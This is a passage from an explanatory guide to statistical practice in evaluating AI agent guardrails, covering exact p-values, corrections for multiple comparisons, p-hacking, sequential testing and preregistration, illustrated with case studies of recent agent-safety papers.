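The constructed example has a paired p-value of about 0.005. If the true effect is 10 points, a new evaluation on 100 different tasks would have about an 80% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05 and a 31% chance of giving one below 0.001. Such a replication costs far less than one with human subjects, so a team that wants to convince readers could run it. Rerunning the original 100 tasks would be less informative, because it would repeat any luck in the choice of tasks.

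### Why the exact p-value is more useful

A result reported as "p < 0.001" could have a p-value of 0.0009 or 0.000000001. By the formula of Sellke and colleagues, a p-value of 0.0009 multiplies the odds of a real effect by at most 58, while a p-value of 0.000000001 multiplies them by at most about 18 million.

Readers who know only that a p-value is below 0.001 may overestimate the evidence. If one guardrail in ten works and the evaluations have almost perfect power, about 0.9% of all results with p below 0.001 are false positives, compared with at least 14% of results with p close to 0.001. The first rate is lower because it also covers results with much smaller p-values. Sellke and colleagues call it "an egregious mistake" to replace an exact value such as 0.049 with the statement that p is below 0.05.

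An exact p-value also lets readers check the analysis. In the constructed example, a difference of 10 points with p = 0.00026 implies a z-score of 3.65, and so a standard error of 10/3.65 = 2.74 points. That matches the standard error for 500 independent runs per system, so a reader can tell that the team ignored the grouping of runs by task, even if the paper doesn't mention it. From "p < 0.001" alone, the reader could work out only that the standard error was at most about 3.04 points, which is much weaker evidence of this. Readers also need the exact value to correct for the number of comparisons.

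### What a tiny p-value can't rule out

A smaller p-value makes luck a less plausible explanation for a result, but it doesn't make bias any less plausible. Suppose a guardrail has no effect, and the agent is unsafe in 20% of runs with or without it. But the guardrail adds text to the logs that makes the scoring script miss one in 20 unsafe runs, so the measured rate with the guardrail is 19% on average. If the measured rates are exactly 20% and 19%, the p-value is 0.69 with 500 independent runs per system, 0.21 with 5,000 and 0.00007 with 50,000. The extra runs lower the p-value without correcting the scoring error, so the team becomes more confident in a false result.

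A stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is no substitute for fixing measurement error, confounding or selective reporting. Crane (2017), in *Why "Redefining Statistical Significance" Will Not Improve Reproducibility*, calculates that the 0.005 threshold loses almost all its benefit once we account for researchers' tendency to try analyses until one passes.

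Possible bias also limits how much any p-value can prove. Suppose one in 50 evaluations of useless guardrails has a flaw that makes the guardrail look exactly like a working one. An impressive result is then at most 50 times as likely from a working guardrail as from a useless one, so it can multiply the odds that the guardrail works by at most 50, even if the p-value is 10⁻⁵⁷. That is about the same as the limit for p = 0.001. Beyond that point, an evaluation by a separate team with its own tasks and scoring would add more evidence than further runs of the same evaluation, because it would be less likely to have the same flaw.

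## How should many comparisons be corrected for?

The p-value of 0.005 in the constructed example comes from a single comparison, between the guardrail and an unprotected agent. Most evaluations make many more comparisons. A team that tests a new guardrail against three baselines, on agents built on four backbone models, with two benchmarks and two metrics, runs 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 tests.

Suppose that none of the 48 differences is real and that the tests are independent. At a threshold of 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of none in 48 tests is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 8.5%. The team therefore has a 91% chance of at least one false positive, and would get 2.4 on average. At a threshold of 0.001, the chance of at least one falls to 4.7%.

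Statisticians call a set of tests like this a *family*, and the chance of at least one false positive in it is the *family-wise error rate*. A correction for multiple comparisons keeps that rate, or a related one, below a chosen limit, usually 5%.

A result with p below 0.001 passes the simplest correction if the family has 50 tests or fewer. In a larger family, readers need the exact p-value to tell whether the result passes. Families can easily get that large. Arawjo gives the example of eight models combined with five prompts. Comparing every pair of the 40 combinations takes 780 tests, and a p-value then has to be below about 0.00006 to pass.

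### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, m. Equivalently, it multiplies each p-value by m and keeps the threshold at 0.05. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each of m tests has a false-positive rate of 0.05/m, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

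With 50 tests, the limit is 0.05/50 = 0.001, which is the source of the shortcut above. The naive p-value of 0.00026 would stay significant in a family of up to 192 tests, but the paired p-value of about 0.005 would do so only with up to nine tests. To report "p < 0.001 after correction" for 48 tests, a team needs an uncorrected p-value below about 0.00002. With McNemar's exact test, that takes at least 17 disagreements, even if all of them favor the guardrail.

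*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m. If it passes, the team compares the next one with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. The team stops at the first failure and treats that comparison and all those with larger p-values as not significant.

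These looser limits still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose the guardrail truly makes no difference in m₀ of the comparisons. When the team reaches the first of those m₀ on its sorted list, at least m₀ comparisons remain, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05/m₀. The 5% bound then follows from Bonferroni's argument applied to those m₀ tests alone.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The team again sorts the p-values, but compares the one at rank i with 0.05 × i/m. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

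Here are the limits for a family of five tests:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Significant results** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

Without correction, four of the five would be significant, the same four as with Benjamini–Hochberg. Many papers report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. The p-value of 0.012 becomes 0.06 with Bonferroni, 0.036 with Holm and 0.02 with Benjamini–Hochberg.

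Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. If a team declares 40 results significant, it should expect up to two to be false, and it won't know which. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated. This is reasonable when a team screens a guardrail against 200 types of attack to decide which ones to study further, since the follow-up will expose most of the mistakes. The method is poorly suited to supporting a headline claim about one particular baseline.

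Easy comparisons also loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg limits for hard ones. Suppose a team compares its guardrail with the best existing one on four backbone models and gets p-values of 0.04, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The smallest has an adjusted value of 0.16. The team then adds 12 comparisons with unprotected agents, all with p below 0.0001. The 0.04 now has rank 13 of 16, so its adjusted value is 0.04 × 16/13 = 0.049, and the team can report a significant win over the best existing guardrail. With Holm's procedure, the adjusted value stays at 0.16 however many easy wins the team adds.

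### Tests that share data

The 48 tests in a typical study overlap because all three baselines are compared with the same guardrail runs. If the guardrail was lucky in those runs, all three gaps look too large. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when tests overlap, but they are stricter than they need to be. For example, if all 48 tests were copies of one test, Bonferroni would still multiply the p-value by 48, even though no correction would be necessary.

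*Dunnett's test*, which Charles Dunnett published in 1955, compares several treatments with one control group. In a guardrail study, the new guardrail acts as the control because every comparison includes it. The test calculates how large the largest gap would be by chance, given that all the gaps share the new guardrail's results. With three baselines, equal numbers of runs and large samples, a gap has to reach 2.35 standard errors, which is only slightly below the 2.39 required under Bonferroni and well above the 1.96 for a single test. Dunnett's test also assumes normally distributed outcomes with equal variances, which is a bad fit for a guardrail that almost never fails.

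Resampling methods estimate the overlap from the data instead. In the *Romano–Wolf procedure*, the team first divides each gap by its standard error. It then redraws the tasks at random thousands of times, keeping all the systems' results on a task together. It shifts the redrawn gaps so that they average zero, as they would if there were no real differences. The adjusted p-value for the largest observed gap is the share of redraws in which the largest shifted gap is at least as big. The team then removes that comparison and repeats the calculation for the next largest gap. If the comparisons overlap heavily, the largest shifted gap tends to be smaller than with independent comparisons, so the correction is milder.

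*Shaffer's procedure* uses the logical links between hypotheses rather than correlation. If systems A and B are equally safe, and so are B and C, then A and C must be too. Of the three "no difference" hypotheses, either none, one or all three can therefore be true, but not exactly two. Once the smallest p-value falls below 0.05/3 and the team rejects that hypothesis, at most one of the others can be true, so the team can test each of them at 0.05. Holm would test the second at 0.025.

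Arawjo compared eleven approaches in simulated evaluations that ran 3 to 20 systems on the same items and tested every pair of systems. The error rates below come from simulations with no real differences between systems. Power here is the share of simulations in which the truly best system differed significantly from every other.

| Correction | Family-wise error, pass/fail data | Power, pass/fail data | Family-wise error, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
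|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Romano–Wolf gained only about two percentage points of power over Bonferroni, and Shaffer's much simpler procedure gained as much. The error rates in the table are misleading for Benjamini–Hochberg, which appears to perform best. The method controls the false discovery rate. This also controls the family-wise error rate when no difference is real, because every significant result is then false, but not once some differences are real. Arawjo includes the method for reference only.

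Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. On samples of ten items from real benchmarks, Romano–Wolf's family-wise error rate was 7.8%, above the intended 5%. Arawjo also advises against Romano–Wolf at any sample size if one of the systems has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. This rules it out for many good guardrails, such as one that lets through three of 100 attacks.

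Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm's when a paper compares one guardrail with several baselines but not the baselines with each other. The guardrail can match any subset of the baselines, so no combination of true null hypotheses is impossible, and Shaffer's procedure has none to exclude. Holm's procedure is probably the best choice for most guardrail papers. Readers can apply it themselves using only the p-values, and more elaborate methods improve on it very little.

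### The claim decides the family

Which tests belong in the family depends on what the team wants to claim, not on the algorithms. Suppose the team in the constructed example has tested three baselines, with the same assumptions about correlation and the same 100 unsafe runs out of 500 for the guardrail.

| Baseline | Unsafe runs out of 500 | Paired p-value | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
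| No protection | 150 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| An older guardrail | 138 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| One sentence of safety advice | 110 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the team claims that its guardrail beats *at least one* of the three baselines, it has had three chances to be right by luck, so the p-value must be corrected to 3 × 0.005 = 0.015. (Dunnett's test would give about 0.014.) The confidence intervals should widen too. Arawjo recommends the Šidák method, which uses 98.3% intervals for three comparisons to get 95% confidence in all three at once. The interval for the improvement over no protection widens from 3.0–17.0 points to 1.5–18.5 points.

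If the team claims that its guardrail beats *every* baseline, each of the three tests has to be significant in the guardrail's favor, and no correction is necessary. This is the *intersection–union argument*. If the claim is false, there is at least one baseline that the guardrail doesn't really beat, and the test against that baseline passes by luck at most 5% of the time. Since the team makes the claim only if all three tests pass, it makes a false claim at most 5% of the time. The p-value for "beats every baseline" is therefore the largest of the three, 0.55, so the team can't make the claim.

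Requiring every test to pass lowers power. If each of three tests has 80% power, the chance that all three pass is only 51% when the tests are independent, and somewhat higher when they overlap. With 48 independent tests, even 99% power for each would leave only a 62% chance that all pass. A guardrail that wins significantly in 46 of 48 comparisons may be excellent, but those results don't establish that it wins in all 48.

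Papers often mix the two kinds of claim. Suppose the p-values against three baselines are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.012 on one benchmark and 0.002, 0.03 and 0.20 on another.

| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Beats at least one baseline on each benchmark | Larger of 3 × 0.001 and 3 × 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Beats every baseline on at least one benchmark | 2 × the smaller of 0.012 and 0.20 | 0.024 |
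| Beats every baseline on both benchmarks | Largest of all six | 0.20 |

If the claim is that a system beats at least one baseline, the smallest p-value should be multiplied by the number of comparisons. If the claim is that it beats every baseline, the largest p-value is the one to use, without correction. The second rule also applies to a claim that a guardrail reduces harm and preserves usefulness. Each part has to pass its own test, and neither needs a correction for the other.

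A team can also avoid multiplying by testing its comparisons in a fixed order, which it must choose before it sees the results. It tests each comparison at 0.05 and stops at the first one that isn't significant. The family-wise error rate stays at 5%, because any false claim requires a false positive on the earliest comparison in the list that has no real difference. In the example, the order "no protection, older guardrail, safety advice" would let the team claim wins over no protection and over the older guardrail, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.03. If it had put safety advice first, it could claim nothing.

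### Whether to correct at all

With Holm's correction, the comparison with the older guardrail is no longer significant, although the data for that comparison have not changed. Some methodologists think this is absurd.

Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist, opposed routine corrections in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that they assume a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, when empirical research depends on assuming the opposite. He also preferred that researchers follow up some false leads rather than miss real effects because of corrections. Thomas Perneger (1998), in *What's Wrong with Bonferroni Adjustments*, objected that corrections make the interpretation of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. A team that tested only the older guardrail could report a significant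 improvement, while a team that ran more tests could not, even with identical data on that guardrail.

The loss of power that worries Rothman is large. A test with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 has 66% power after a Bonferroni correction for three tests and 32% after a correction for 48.

His point about the universal null hypothesis is weaker. Holm's procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% whichever of the differences are real, so researchers can use it without assuming that none of them are. Andrew Frane (2019), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, complains that researchers keep citing fallacious arguments to defend uncorrected tests.

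Mark Rubin makes a more careful case in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (2021). He accepts a correction for claims that at least one test shows an effect and rejects it for claims that every test does, in line with the intersection–union argument. He also rejects it when researchers draw a separate conclusion from each test. On this view, "our guardrail beats the older one (p = 0.03)" is a claim about one comparison. If the older guardrail is really just as good, the chance of making that claim by mistake is 5% at a threshold of 0.05, regardless of what else the team tested. In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024), he argues that researchers who apply a Bonferroni correction and then discuss each hypothesis separately are controlling an error rate that is irrelevant to their conclusions.

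Rubin's logic holds for a comparison that the team would have reported prominently whatever the outcome, but it is less convincing for headlines. Suppose a team runs 48 tests, finds three significant results and builds its abstract around them. Each test had a 5% false-positive rate, as Rubin says, but the team would have featured three different comparisons if those had been significant instead. It is in effect claiming that at least one of the 48 comparisons shows a real difference, even though it names specific baselines. A result needs a correction if the paper would have made much the same claim had another comparison been the significant one.

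Sander Greenland (2021), in *Analysis Goals, Error-Cost Sensitivity, and Analysis Hacking*, argues that neither always correcting nor never correcting is justifiable. He wants researchers to weigh the costs of each kind of error, as Lakens and colleagues do for thresholds, and notes that people with different stakes will disagree about those costs. He prefers hierarchical models to conventional corrections. These models are related to the mixed-effects models described earlier. They estimate all 48 differences together and pull each towards their average, moving the noisiest estimates furthest. An isolated large improvement on one benchmark therefore shrinks unless strong data support it.

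A paper that lists every test with its exact, uncorrected p-value is useful even to readers who disagree about correction. Those who share Rothman's view can use the values as they are, and the others can quickly apply Holm's procedure. The list has to include tests the team would rather leave out, and readers usually can't check whether it does.

### Narrow and wide families in practice

Published studies differ widely in which tests they group into a family. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, studied how reading a web page affects an agent's willingness to comply with harmful requests. For each of eight models, they made five comparisons between conditions that differed in how, or whether, the page was supplied. They applied Holm's correction separately to each model's five tests, and 34 of the 40 results were significant.

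With separate families, each model has its own 5% chance of a false positive. If no difference were real and the models were independent, the chance of at least one false positive across all eight would be about 34%. The choice made almost no difference in this study because most of the p-values are very small. A correction over all 40 tests, worked back from the published values, would remove only one of the 34 significant results, the Gemma-3-12B comparison between pasting the page into the prompt and not providing it. Its adjusted p-value would rise from 0.016 to about 0.056.

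Correcting within a narrow family of tests is riskier when researchers then pick out the most striking results. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) tested whether language models give different advice to people whose names suggest high or low social status. Nine subject areas, three models and about ten measures of the response make roughly 270 tests, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce 13 or 14 false positives if names made no difference. Even a p-value just below 0.001 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for that many tests. The paper concentrates on employment advice, where the effects were largest. The researchers controlled the false discovery rate only within each comparison of word use, and they acknowledge that patterns across subject areas are descriptive.

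Chandrahas (2026) argues in *evalci* that the correction has to cover every comparison performed, including those that the paper doesn't highlight. The paper presents a software library of that name for comparing language models, and tries it on the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Readers of the ranking will mostly look at the eight gaps between neighbouring models, but the library tests all 36 pairs.

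After Holm's correction over the 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in first place, and GPT-4o. A plain z-test on the published scores gives p-values between 0.017 and 0.03 for the three gaps, so each would have been significant at the 0.05 level on its own. The analysis used an unpaired test because the results on individual questions weren't public. A paired test would probably have more power, and some of the three gaps might be significant under it.

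All three gaps have the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because Holm's procedure doesn't let an adjusted p-value be lower than the one before it in the sorted list. The other 33 pairs pass first, so the smallest of the three remaining p-values is multiplied by three, which gives 0.065. Multiplying the next two by two and one gives smaller values, so both are raised to 0.065.

This also means that the choice between 8 and 36 tests doesn't affect these three results. In a family of only the eight neighbouring pairs, five would pass first and the same three would remain, with the same multipliers. Under Bonferroni, the multiplier would be 8 or 36, depending on the family chosen. Holm's procedure often makes the exact size of a family less important, provided that the additional tests are clearly significant. Additional tests that are not significant count in full towards the multipliers.

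The other five gaps between neighbours all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, evidently because the smallest p-value the resampling could produce was 0.0001, which the correction multiplies by 36. To report "p < 0.001" after correcting for 36 tests, an analyst would need more than 36,000 random combinations. Chandrahas recommends using more resamples for very small p-values.

### A study with 48 contrasts

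*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) has as many tests as the hypothetical guardrail paper. It investigates why language models rarely point out mistakes in their own reasoning. The researchers planted a false step in a model's reasoning, such as a wrong multiplication, and asked the model to audit its work. They then repeated the test with an exact copy of the false step presented as coming from outside, in one of four forms, such as a message from the user or an entry in the agent's memory. The four forms and 12 combinations of model and subject made 48 contrasts, each on 30 tasks.

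Without correction, 31 of the 48 contrasts were significant at 0.05, and 27 of those had p below 0.001. After Holm's correction, 28 remained significant, and the number of combinations with at least one significant contrast fell from ten to nine. The study's main conclusion therefore still holds.

The 27 contrasts with p below 0.001 were bound to stay significant after correction, because Bonferroni's limit for 48 contrasts is 0.05/48, or 0.00104. The 28th had a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, so it almost certainly missed that limit. Holm's limit for it was higher, at 0.05/21, or 0.0024, because 27 contrasts had already been accepted and 21 were left.

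However, a correction only adjusts the p-values it is applied to, and some of these depend heavily on the choice of test. In two of the 27 contrasts, the number of tasks on which the model rejected the false step rose by only eight out of 30. Even if the model did worse on none of the other tasks, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, which is far from significant after a correction for 48 tests. Chen and colleagues used a bootstrap instead. A random redraw of the 30 tasks shows no improvement only if it misses all eight changed tasks, which has a probability of (22/30)³⁰, or about 0.00009. This implies a two-sided p-value of about 0.0002, roughly 40 times smaller than the one from McNemar's test.

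If McNemar's exact test replaced the bootstrap, at most 25 of the 48 contrasts could survive Holm's correction, even if no model did worse on any task. Switching tests would therefore remove at least three results, as many as the correction did.

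## What if some comparisons were run and not reported?

Readers can apply Holm's procedure only to the tests they know about. The team in the constructed example may have tried several wordings of the guardrail's prompt on the same 100 tasks, switched LLM judges halfway through, and dropped a benchmark on which the guardrail had no effect. The paper could leave all of this out and still report the paired p-value of 0.005.

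*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists choices of this kind, including the model version, the random seed, the number of retries and the treatment of refusals. Vaccaro tested 2,430 combinations of settings for anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it. Depending on the combination, language models showed human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models from different families that all agreed and presented them as a robustness check. This was a behavioural experiment, but a team evaluating a guardrail makes most of the same choices.

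In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated studies in which researchers could use four common practices. They could measure a second outcome, add a few participants, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions. Although there was no real effect, 61% of the simulated studies found a significant result at a threshold of 0.05, and 21.5% did at 0.01. Using similar practices in a real experiment, they also found that students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who had heard another song (p = 0.040).

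A threshold of 0.001 gives more protection, because a useless guardrail would need about 1,400 independent attempts for an even chance of one significant win. That is too many experiments for a psychology lab, but software can run them by varying prompts and settings automatically.

### One test can hide many

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researchers can have this problem even if they run only one test and don't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose half of the attacks in an evaluation arrive by email and half through web pages, and the guardrail does nothing. The team sees a larger gap on the web pages, reasons that web pages have more room for hidden text, and tests only those. If the emails had shown the larger gap, the team would have tested those instead and had an equally sensible explanation. Its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%,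 the same as if it had run both tests and reported the better one.

A p-value depends on what the team would have done with the other datasets that chance could have produced. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement says that readers need to know at least how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replies that this is not enough, because such a list leaves out analyses the researchers would have run on different data.

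Many researchers who ran only one analysis would insist that they would have run the same one whatever the data showed. Gelman and Loken find this implausible without a written plan, partly because similar studies of the same topic often exclude different data. They have more sympathy for researchers who say a paper should report whatever the data revealed, but point out that the p-value then loses its usual meaning.

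They also say that the problem is small when effects are large and measurements are precise. The 42-point reduction in harm with RoboSafe would hold for almost any choice of subset, but a 2-point lead over the best existing guardrail might not.

### Why the best variant looks better than it is

Suppose a team tries ten wordings of a useless guardrail's prompt on the same 100 tasks, with one run per task. The true unsafe-action rate is 30% with every wording. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points. Some of that luck is common to all ten wordings because they share the tasks. If the measured rates have a correlation of 0.5, the part that differs between wordings has a standard deviation of 4.6 × √0.5, or 3.2 points. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best wording will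 have an average measured rate of

30 − 1.54 × 3.2 = 25%.

The 5-point improvement is pure luck, and on new tasks the rate would return to 30% on average. The illusory improvement would be 1.8 points with two wordings and about 8 points with 100. Picking the best of several random seeds or training runs has the same effect.

On the same assumptions, the best of ten wordings would beat an unprotected agent with p < 0.05 about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single wording. It would reach p < 0.001 about 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.05%. Picking the best of ten is therefore unlikely to produce p < 0.001 on its own, but it will routinely exaggerate an improvement.

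Companies have done this on a larger scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's rules let a company publish its best variant's score and withhold the others.

A small test set also makes it easy to pick the wrong variant. Arawjo tested eight prompts that told a small language model how to sort customer-support tickets. He ran each prompt five times on 120 tickets and treated those results as the truth, then drew 20 of the tickets at random, 5,000 times. The prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was sub-optimal in 43% of draws. That is better than a blind guess, which would be wrong seven times in eight if one prompt is best, but it is a poor basis for naming a winner. A corrected analysis could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws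 with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

### Stopping once the result is significant

A team can also check its p-value as the runs come in and stop when it falls below the threshold. Simmons and colleagues simulated researchers who tested 20 people per group and added 10 more per group if the result was not significant. This raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. Starting with 10 people per group and testing after each additional person per group, up to 50, raised it to 22%. If a team could keep adding runs forever and checked after each one, a useless guardrail would eventually pass any threshold, including 0.001.

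*Sequential tests* allow repeated checks. The simplest kind uses the same stricter threshold at every check. For example, a team that plans five equally spaced checks can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each.

Newer methods, which use *e-values*, don't require a fixed number of checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a fair game. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and stakes half of the current total on each task where the guardrail and the baseline disagree. A fix multiplies the total by 1.5, and a break multiplies it by 0.5. If the guardrail makes no difference, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, and the chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most one in 1,000. The team can therefore stop testing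 as soon as the total reaches an amount chosen beforehand.

This flexibility reduces the test's power. After 14 fixes and 4 breaks, the bettor has 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁴, or about $18, just short of the $20 needed for significance at 0.05. The one-sided McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.015 for the same counts.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which researchers stop testing when their estimate is precise enough, whether or not it favors the new system. The method assumes that the tasks come in random order, but Inspect, a common evaluation framework, doesn't shuffle them by default. It also assumes that the model doesn't change during the evaluation. None of these methods protects against a team that changes the metric or drops a benchmark.

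### Fresh tasks and complete records

The most direct remedy for tuning on the test tasks is a *held-out test set*, which the team leaves untouched until the system is final and then uses once. If the team looks at the result, adjusts the prompt and tests again, the held-out tasks become tuning tasks. The same rule applies to human labels that will be used to correct an LLM judge's scores. Arawjo considers adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at those labels akin to *p-hacking* (trying analyses until one is significant).

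When there are few tasks, holding some back substantially weakens the comparison. If the team in the constructed example used half of its 100 tasks for tuning, the 10-point gap would shrink from 2.80 standard errors to 1.98, and the paired p-value would rise from 0.005 to 0.048.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use the fresh tasks more efficiently. After tuning, researchers freeze a shortlist of candidates and split a new set of tasks in two many times. In each split, they use one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure performance. The average across splits estimates how well the selection rule performs, rather than how well one candidate scored by luck. The method's statistical guarantees cover only what happens after the shortlist is frozen.

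Another remedy is to publish every run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score it records, with no option to withdraw one. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) recommends keeping a register of every excluded run and why it was excluded. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to also report the result with the excluded cases put back.

Vaccaro notes that releasing the code lets others reproduce the final analysis but doesn't reveal the prompts and models that the researchers tried and abandoned. Even a complete record of what they tried depends on their honesty, and it can't include the analyses they would have run if the data had been different.

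### Preregistration and its limits

In a *preregistration*, researchers record their hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules in a dated document before they collect the data. They have then decided what they will do whatever the data show, which removes the ambiguity that concerns Gelman and Loken. Gelman and Loken don't recommend preregistration for everything, because much of their own best work came from looking at data. In fields where new data are easy to collect, they suggest exploring first and then running a second, preregistered experiment. Researchers could do this for most agent evaluations.

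Preregistration is easier to abuse when data are cheap, because a team can run the whole evaluation in secret and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro quotes an objection by Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, and wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, though this helps only if they are honest.

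*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger safeguard. Researchers register their analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they can't have tried in advance. The paper tests this with prompts and settings that can produce false findings, such as that AI wrote some peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Seven configurations produced a false finding on an existing model, and six of them did not on the next one. A guardrail team could do the same with a new backbone model. A failure to replicate would be harder to interpret, though, because a prompt may genuinely work on one model and not on another.

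Papers also differ in how firmly they commit to a plan. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) registered its hypotheses publicly, but acknowledges that exploratory tests had already informed them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) used four internal plans for its trained detectors, and the researchers last revised one of them after they knew the results. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) dropped one agent after a pilot, but did so under a stopping rule it had registered beforehand. A p-value is weaker evidence if the plan for it came after the results.

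### A significant result that failed its own test

An assistant that remembers its user can misuse those memories, for example by letting a stored preference change its answer to a factual question. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding tested a filter that splits memories into small units and admits only those that suit the current question. They set a decision rule before collecting the data. The failure rate, pooled over four tasks with 300 cases each, had to fall by at least 10 percentage points with p below 0.05, and accuracy could not fall by more than 3 points on any task.

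| Task | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a factual question despite a stored preference | 45.2% | 20.4% |
| Keep a preference out of unrelated topics | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| Follow the evidence when a memory contradicts it | 91.7% | 84.0% |
| Use a preference when it is relevant | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| **All four tasks** | **46.2%** | **37.4%** |

The pooled failure rate fell by 8.8 points (p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹²), but accuracy on the fourth task fell from 66.3% to 60.3%. The filter therefore missed both the 10-point target and the limit on lost accuracy, and Liu and Ding say so in their abstract.

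Without the rule, the team could easily have reported a success. The fourth task measures missed opportunities to be helpful, so they could reasonably have left it out of a measure of harm. Failures on the other three tasks fell by an average of 13.5 points, which would have exceeded the 10-point target. Omitting the fourth task would also have removed the loss of accuracy from the paper. As Gelman and Loken point out, this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

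The study also includes a variant whose early advantage did not replicate. Liu and Ding compared two ways of arranging the admitted memories in the prompt. During the design phase, on a single model, one arrangement reduced failures to make good use of memories from 9.9% to 2.2% (p = 0.039), so they adopted it. In a preregistered comparison on four other models, that arrangement did better on one, worse on another and the same on two, with no significant differences.

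The plans came out with the paper, but it names no outside registry, so readers have to trust the dates it gives. The paper also flags two sets of analyses that had no separate preregistration. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 11 points, so the true reduction could be above the 10-point target.

### A fixed plan without public registration

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested whether agents make fewer mistakes when their tools provide better information, such as whether an action took effect before the connection failed. The main analysis made seven comparisons, pooled over three language models. All seven had a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.0007, the lowest the test could produce with 10,000 random permutations.

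Wang fixed the analysis plan before inspecting the combined results for the three models, but did not preregister it publicly and may already have seen results for individual models. Wang also froze the tasks, the simulated failures and the main outcome measures before any language model ran, and kept earlier, invalidated results on record but excluded them from the analysis.

The lack of registration hardly matters for the largest effects. When a connection failed, agents that could resume an interrupted action recovered in all 72 matched pairs, and agents without that ability recovered in none. No choice of test or subset could reverse that result. Registration matters more for a feature that let agents check whether an action had worked, which reduced false claims about the outcome by 27.8 points on average. That reduction depended strongly on the model, so the choice of models could have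 changed the result considerably.

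## How large is the improvement, and what does it cost?

Whether a guardrail is worth installing depends on how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it disrupts. It may prevent too little or disrupt too much even if the team preregistered its analysis, reported every run and got a tiny p-value.

### Five ways to express one improvement

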